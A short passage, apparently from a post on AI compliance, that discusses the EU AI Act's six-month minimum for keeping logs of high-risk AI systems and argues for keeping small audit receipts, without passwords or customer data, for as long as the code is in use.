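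Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. Logs kept for only six months wouldn't help an auditor who asked about the reset link a year later. Receipts are small and can omit passwords and customer data, so the project could reasonably keep them for as long as the code is in use.
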